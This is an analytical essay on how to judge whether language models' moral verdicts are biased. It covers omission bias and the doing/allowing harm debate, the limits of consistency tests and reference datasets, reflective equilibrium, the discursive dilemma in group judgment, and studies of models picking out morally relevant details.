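Calling an effect a bias requires a standard, so people who disagree about the standard may disagree about whether the effect is a bias. No moral theory gives any weight to whether an option comes first or second, so evaluators can remove order effects without first settling a question in ethics. It is harder to decide whether the effect of the narrator's point of view is a bias, because knowing who is speaking can help a judge guess what the story leaves out. Omission bias is harder still, because whether it is a bias at all depends on an old dispute about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it.

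The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out the main positions. In 1975 James Rachels compared two men who want their young cousin dead. Smith drowns the boy in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thinks the men behave equally badly. Since the cases differ only in that one man kills the boy and the other lets him die, he concludes that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

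Frances Kamm doubts that the cases are equal. She thinks that if killing one of the men could bring the boy back, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. Warren Quinn instead holds that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but that unjustified examples of each can still be equally bad. He compares this to entering a home without permission. The police need less justification than an ordinary citizen, but an unjustified break-in by the police is no better than one by a citizen.

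Quinn also explains why harm should be harder to justify. If others could injure or kill a person whenever they stood to gain more than the person lost, that person's body would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that other rules, such as one protecting only the upper half of the body, would also give people some say over their bodies, and that Quinn has not shown what is special about protection from harm. Fiona Woollard tries to fill this gap by arguing that a person's body is truly their own only if others may not harm it or demand its use whenever they need help. Jonathan Bennett, by contrast, thinks that people do harm when most of their alternatives would have avoided it, and allow harm when most would not. The number of alternatives seems to have no moral importance, so on his account neither does the distinction between doing and allowing harm.

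### Can someone consistently refuse twice?

Lee and colleagues assume that anyone who applies an ethical theory consistently will favour the same outcome in both versions of a dilemma. OMIT therefore counts answering no to both versions as a bias. For the same reason, Lee and colleagues set aside any philosopher who answered no twice when they looked for disagreement between their five role-played philosophers. But someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it can reject the assumption.

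In one of Kamm's examples, a trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it towards five others. Kamm holds that the bystander must not turn it. If the two groups swapped places, the bystander must still not turn it, by the same reasoning. Different people die in each case, but the bystander follows the same rule in both, which is not to kill people merely to save an equal number.

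The reasoning extends to unequal harms. Suppose that someone gives a harm they do k times the weight of a harm they allow, where k is at least 1. Let S be how bad it is for the injured deer to go on suffering, and D how bad it is for the deer to die. In the first version, having the friend kill the deer means doing D, and refusing means allowing S. In the second, stopping the friend means doing S, and refusing means allowing D. This person will intervene in the first version if kD < S, and in the second if kS < D. They will refuse both times if neither harm is more than k times as bad as the other:

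1/k ≤ D/S ≤ k

| Suffering (S) | Death (D) | Weight on harm done (k) | Have the deer killed? | Stop the friend? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 1 | Yes (7 < 10) | No (10 > 7) |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | No (14 > 10) | No (20 > 7) |
| 20 | 7 | 2 | Yes (14 < 20) | No (40 > 7) |

The first row describes someone who sees no difference between doing and allowing, and who favours a quick death in both versions. The person in the second row agrees that death is the lesser harm, but does not think the difference is large enough to justify killing. A defender of the distinction can therefore answer no to both versions without contradiction, so two noes may express a principle. Answering yes to both is a fault on either view, because kD < S and kS < D cannot both be true when k is at least 1.

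A fixed multiplier is a simplification. Shelly Kagan has argued against the assumption that each moral factor contributes a separate amount to a total, so the weight on doing harm might vary with the case. The model still provides a way to tell a defender of the distinction from someone who merely prefers inaction. As one outcome becomes much worse than the other, the defender will start to favour the milder outcome in both versions, as in the last row, while the person who prefers inaction will keep saying no. OMIT's rates cannot show this difference because they count every pair of noes alike.

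The principle also covers fewer cases than it may seem to, because a person can allow harm by acting. In an example from Jeff McMahan, a client learns that their accountant has misunderstood them and is about to give a tenth of the client's income to save people in a poor village. The client phones to stop the payment. This is an act, but the client seems only to have let the villagers die. A person who thinks they have no duty to give could therefore refuse to order such a payment, and could also cancel one that was about to be made. The distinction between doing and allowing harm gives them no reason to refuse both to order the payment and to cancel it.

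Philosophers would probably disagree about the deer for the same reason. Stopping the friend removes something that would have ended the deer's suffering, without injuring the deer. Quinn and Bennett treat removing such protection as doing harm, while Philippa Foot's followers usually treat it as allowing harm. For Foot's followers, the second version is then a choice between allowing one harm and allowing another, and they should allow the lesser one. If death were the lesser harm, but by too small a margin to justify killing, they would still refuse both to have the deer killed and to stop the friend. If suffering were the lesser harm, they would refuse to have the deer killed and would stop the friend.

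Consent narrows the defence further, because Quinn's right is a right against unwanted harm. Lee and colleagues describe a model that would let a patient's scheduled operation go ahead but would not arrange the same operation if nobody had scheduled it. If the patient wants whichever option is medically better, arranging the operation does not violate their rights, so the distinction cannot justify treating the two cases differently. It also cannot explain why models leaned towards inaction in everyday choices, such as whether to see a partner or friends, where neither option would seriously harm anyone.

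Even supporters of the distinction between doing and allowing harm have to stop it from justifying too much inaction. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill point out that almost anything a person does may cause unforeseeable harm in the distant future. If doing harm is especially hard to justify, people should apparently do as little as possible. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) explains that equally likely unforeseeable benefits would not solve this problem for Mogensen and MacAskill, because they deny that doing good has a matching special importance. Charlotte Unruh suggests instead that doing harm is harder to justify only when the act could be expected beforehand to raise somebody's risk of harm.

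The distinction between doing and allowing harm may itself be partly a framing effect. Critics such as Tamara Horowitz have suggested that people think doing harm is worse because they weigh losses more heavily than missed gains, as in the disease problem. Kamm replies with a driver who is taking five healthy people to get anti-venom before a plague of snakes arrives. It seems wrong to run over one healthy person who is blocking the road, even though all six stand to lose their lives, so losses and gains cannot explain every such intuition. But Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that people's moral view of a behaviour influences whether they call it doing or allowing. If so, some people may classify an act as doing harm because they already think it wrong, in which case the classification does not independently support their verdict.

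Finally, the principle might apply to people but not to machines. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kamm notes that if the objection to doing harm comes from the victim's rights, it applies whoever does the harm. If it comes from the agent's personal point of view, it may not apply to a machine that has no experiences. The same two "no" answers could then be defensible from a person but show bias in a model.

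Researchers can reduce bias before philosophers agree. They can remove the effects that no theory defends and, when they report the others, state the standard by which those count as bias. For example, they can say that a model's answers are biased if doing harm is no worse than allowing it. But no method can show that a judge is free of bias by every standard at once, because the standards conflict.

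### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

A judge who always sides with the older person will reach the same verdict when the question is reversed, the options are swapped or the story is retold from the other side, as long as the ages stay the same. This judge passes every paired test of wording, order and point of view because the same error affects both verdicts in each pair.

More cases of the same kind do not help. Ten dilemmas, with two versions of each and two possible answers, allow about a million (4¹⁰) patterns of answers, of which only 1,024 (2¹⁰) are consistent. A consistency test therefore rules out 99.9% of the patterns, but those that remain include every possible combination of views on the ten dilemmas, so two judges can disagree on every case and both pass.

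Clausen and colleagues recommend measuring consistency because it requires no record of what people think. They also cite work by Bonagiri and colleagues which found that a model's accuracy on human labels is a poor guide to its consistency, so neither measure can replace the other. They also describe a stricter test, in which a model must apply a moral theory chosen by the researchers. This would expose the judge who favours age, because that judge would still side with older people when told to maximise well-being. In one study of this kind, models had trouble following policies that conflicted with Western values. However, a model that passes has shown only that it can apply a theory, and that theory may be a bad one.

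Snoswell and colleagues think that, except in extreme cases, researchers should ask whether a judge is reasonable rather than look for the right answer. In their view, a reasonable judge reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike and makes only reasonable mistakes. They argue that people in a diverse society ask this of one another, and that it lets people with different views predict one another's behaviour and cooperate.

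This helps with crude rules. The judge who favours age would also side with an elderly man who had beaten a child, and that verdict is outside any acceptable range. Researchers could add such cases to their tests, along with pairs of cases in which a morally important fact changes and the verdict should change too. Somebody still has to decide which facts are important, but nearly everyone would agree that beating a child is one of them.

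The proposal is weaker on contested questions, where many incompatible verdicts are reasonable. Two judges could agree on every extreme case, give good reasons and never contradict themselves, and still disagree about assisted dying. If there is a right answer, one of them is wrong, and none of these tests can show which. People can also be wrong about which verdicts are reasonable. For example, people once thought it reasonable to deny women the vote.

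Few studies have tested for reasonableness. Only 10 of the 69 that Snoswell and colleagues surveyed checked whether verdicts fell within acceptable limits. None investigated whether the reasons a model gave were the ones that had led to its verdict.

### Who checks the checkers?

Comparing a judge's verdicts with other people's can reveal errors that consistency tests miss, but only to the extent that those other verdicts are good. The table summarises Clausen and colleagues' review of where researchers get these comparison verdicts.

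| Source of verdicts | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Online forums | Many verdicts, and anonymity may make people franker | An unrepresentative group, and sometimes abusive comments |
| Paid crowd workers | Quick to recruit | Often young, liberal and North American |
| Representative surveys | Researchers know whom they sampled | People may give an interviewer the respectable answer |
| Scholars | Carefully tested questions | The theory behind the questions may be wrong |
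| Language models | Fast, and easy to direct | Models end up checking models |

These weaknesses can be hard to see in a finished dataset. ETHICS, one of the most widely used, is meant to represent moral theories such as utilitarianism and deontology. But crowd workers wrote its examples for those theories, and Clausen and colleagues think that some are closer to etiquette or personal preference. A translated version of another benchmark, MMLU, includes questions in many languages about US moral standards in 2020. A model could do badly on the Swahili version by giving answers that most Swahili speakers would accept.

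Datasets also borrow from one another, so a model that does well on two related datasets has not passed two independent checks. Clausen and colleagues write that the "vast majority" of the datasets are related, but their table puts the number at 27 of 45.

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy et al., 2026) points out that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that dividing a number always makes it smaller. Researchers have no answer key for moral questions, so they can correct a moral verdict only with another moral verdict, and then have to ask how reliable the second verdict is.

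Their own experiment has this problem. It tested whether moral philosophers reason better than lay people about everyday moral problems. Members of both groups read new stories, picked out the morally relevant features, weighed them, gave reasons and reached a conclusion. A separate group of 586 lay people then compared the answers in pairs and rated the philosophers no better on any measure. The philosophers may have been no better, or the lay raters may have been unable to tell that they were. Using philosophers as raters would not settle the question, because they might simply prefer the way philosophers write.

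The raters also did not agree very closely. On average, 73% of them chose the more popular answer in a pair. If the eight or so raters for each comparison had chosen at random, the more popular answer would still have received about 64% of the votes.

### Can imperfect checks correct one another?

The regress depends on the idea that every check must itself be tested by a more reliable one. Supporters of reflective equilibrium reject this. Nelson Goodman proposed in the 1950s that people justify rules of logic by adjusting rules and particular inferences until they fit together, and John Rawls later applied the idea to ethics. A person starts with moral judgements made in good conditions and with principles that might explain them. Where the two conflict, the person revises whichever seems less credible. Any judgement or principle can be revised, so none has to serve as a foundation.

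Solving a crossword works much the same way. Any answer may be wrong, including the first, but each has to fit its clue and the answers that cross it, so an error usually conflicts with other answers in the grid.

Norman Daniels described a wider version of reflective equilibrium, in which moral views also have to fit with other things people know, including evidence from psychology. For example, someone who learns that people's verdicts on the trolley case depend on what they read beforehand has a reason to trust their own verdict less. Researchers could use their imperfect sources similarly, checking surveys, philosophers and models against one another without treating any of them as the final authority.

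Richard Brandt objected that making a set of prejudices fit together does not make them true. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath developed a similar objection. They imagine someone who sincerely judges that people are sometimes required to kill at random. That person could make all their views fit together perfectly and still be badly wrong. Defenders of the method can reply that anyone who calls the conclusion wrong is also relying on a considered judgement, and that no rival method avoids relying on such judgements.

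Forum users and philosophers can correct each other without either being a perfect judge, provided that they make different errors. But a bias that every source shares causes no disagreement, so comparing the sources does not reveal it. In many societies that kept slaves, popular opinion, law and philosophy largely agreed that slavery was acceptable. People eventually recognised this error, and may find others. Any particular shared bias is therefore a practical problem that new evidence or new critics can solve. The only logical limit is that agreement among the sources can never prove that no shared bias is left.

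### Consistent judges, inconsistent group

A group can contradict itself even if its members are all consistent and unbiased. Suppose three members of a hospital committee must decide whether a doctor may break a patient's confidence. They agree that the doctor may do so if and only if the patient is a serious danger to someone else (p) and such a danger outweighs the duty of confidentiality (q).

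| Member | Is the patient a danger? (p) | Does danger outweigh confidentiality? (q) | May the doctor tell? (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Every row is consistent except the last, where the majority accepts both conditions but rejects the conclusion that follows from them. The doctor must keep quiet if the chair asks for a vote on the conclusion, but may tell if the chair asks for a vote on each condition and draws the conclusion from the results. The group's verdict therefore depends on how the chair puts the question, a framing effect that no individual member shows.

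Legal scholars had noticed this problem in courts with several judges. List and Pettit (2002) proved in *Aggregating sets of judgments* that it is not peculiar to majority voting. Their theorem applies to two or more judges who decide on at least two independent propositions, a compound such as "p and q", and the negations of all of these. Each judge's views must be complete, consistent and include whatever follows from them. No method of combining such views can meet all of the following conditions:

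- It works for every possible combination of consistent individual views (universal domain).
- It treats all judges alike, so that exchanging two judges' views never changes the result (anonymity).
- It decides each proposition only from the judges' views on that proposition, and uses the same rule for every proposition (systematicity).
- It always produces a group view that is complete, consistent and includes whatever follows from it (collective rationality).

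The committee example proves the theorem for three judges. By anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many members accept it. If two members accept p, then one accepts "not p", and the group has to accept exactly one of these. So the group either accepts propositions with two votes and rejects those with one, or does the reverse. Under the first rule, the committee accepts p and q, which have two votes each, but rejects "p and q", which has one. Under the second, it accepts "p and q" but rejects both p and q. Either way, its judgements are inconsistent. A similar argument covers any larger odd number of judges. With an even number, the rule fails when there is a tie, because p and "not p" then have equal support.

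The theorem shows only that a contradiction is possible. Snoswell and colleagues cite it when they make the stronger claim that a whole population's combined moral judgements will very probably be inconsistent. If three judges decided p and q by tossing coins, the contradiction in the table would arise in 6 of 64 equally likely cases, or about 9%. For very large groups deciding the same way, the figure approaches 25%. Real judges do not decide at random, so the true rate could be higher or lower. The risk rises when a group has to decide many connected questions.

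A group can also avoid the problem by giving up one of the conditions. In *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions*, List (2002) showed that majority voting is consistent if the judges can be lined up so that, for each proposition, everyone who accepts it stands on one side of everyone who rejects it. With an odd number of judges, the majority then agrees with the judge in the middle. The committee cannot be lined up this way. A and B must stand together because they accept p, and A and C must stand together because they accept q, so A has to be in the middle. But only A accepts "p and q", which leaves someone who rejects it on each side. If C rejected q as well as p, the order A, B, C would work, and the committee would adopt B's consistent view that the patient is dangerous but the doctor may not tell.

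Discussion might bring members' views into such an order, but nobody can guarantee it. If it doesn't, a committee can give up systematicity by always voting on the conditions and drawing the conclusion from them. It can also give up anonymity by letting one member decide, or completeness by leaving some questions open. Voting on the conditions is often the most attractive choice, because the committee can then give the patient reasons for its decision. But here it lets the doctor tell, even though two of the three members think the doctor may not. The designers of a panel of machine judges can also prevent the contradiction, but they have to decide in advance which of these properties to give up.

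### When ignoring a detail means ignoring a reason

A judge who ignored every detail of a case would pass every test for irrelevant influences, but would also miss the details that should affect the judgement. In practice, a remedy has to remove responses to irrelevant details without weakening responses to relevant ones.

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, question whether developers should always try to remove cognitive biases from language models. Their article is an argument and reports no new data. They agree that developers should remove social stereotypes, but argue that some cognitive biases are useful adaptations to particular situations. For example, people prefer a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% death rate, although the figures mean the same. A doctor may choose one of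 these descriptions with the alternative treatments in mind, to give the patient a reference point for the decision.

This example is most convincing if the doctor's choice of words carries information. Suppose doctors tend to talk about survival when a treatment compares well with the alternatives. A patient who responds to the wording is then using real information about the treatment. In a survey where researchers assign the wording at random, the same response is a mistake. Whether sensitivity to wording is a bias can therefore depend on how the wording was chosen.

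They also argue that removing a bias does not make a model neutral. A self-driving car that never swerves will hit three pedestrians even when swerving would hit only one, and not swerving is as much a choice as swerving. Correcting the car means deciding what it should do. Similarly, anyone who makes a model's answers about the deer consistent has to choose an outcome for the deer, because either outcome could be applied consistently.

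Dentella and colleagues extend this reasoning to biases that researchers have found only in models, such as the yes-no bias, but it is less persuasive there. A tendency to choose the word "no" is not an adaptation to anything in a moral dilemma, and it is hard to see whose values it could represent. Developers may have to make a moral choice when they decide which consistent answers to aim for, but that is no reason to keep the inconsistent ones. The article argues well against removing every cognitive bias indiscriminately, but it does not show that all of them should be kept.

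Training can make a model less responsive in general. Consistency training, for example, weakened the influence of correct hints as well as wrong ones. But Kilov and colleagues' study suggests that picking out what matters is a separate skill, which standard tests hardly measure. Snoswell and colleagues found that almost all studies use short cases in which someone has already selected the morally relevant facts. They loosely estimate that whoever selects these facts has done 99% of the model's work for it.

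Kilov and colleagues tested six models on two sets of 12 stories. The first set came from published research, and raters thought the models were at least as good as lay people at every task. The second set was new. Its stories mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded language. On these stories, raters thought three models were worse than lay people at identifying what mattered. The published coefficients imply that raters would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer to a lay person's 41% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash's 45% and DeepSeek V3's 47%. Claude's figure on the first set was 53%.

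These gaps are modest, and all of the models are now old. The stories in the second set were unpublished as well as cluttered, so the models may have done better on the first set partly because they had seen those stories in training. The researchers had also picked the best of several lay answers to each story, which made the human standard harder to beat. The study still shows why a model's performance on tidy cases is weak evidence of how it will do on untidy ones.

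Researchers can address this by training and testing models for both skills together. For every pair of cases that differ in an irrelevant detail, where the verdict should stay the same, they can write another pair that differ in a similar but relevant detail, where the verdict should change. A model that ignored all such details would fail half of these tests. Where people agree about which details matter, a model could in principle pass them all.

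Bias cannot be removed completely when a detail is sometimes a reason and sometimes an accident, and nothing else in the case shows which. Suppose a doctor's choice between "90% survive" and "10% die" reflects a real opinion of the treatment in 60% of consultations and is arbitrary in the rest. A patient who always takes the wording as a hint will be wrong 40% of the time, and one who always ignores it will be wrong 60% of the time. Training cannot reduce the error below 40%, because no rule that uses only the wording can do better.

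More information would help. The patient can ask how the treatment compares with the alternatives, and once they know, the wording no longer matters. Only three of the 69 studies in Snoswell and colleagues' survey tested whether models know when to ask for more information. Kilov and colleagues had six models name any further facts that would help. Raters thought four of them did this better than lay people on the published stories, but on the cluttered stories, where asking would be most useful, only Gemini 1.5 Flash had a notable advantage.
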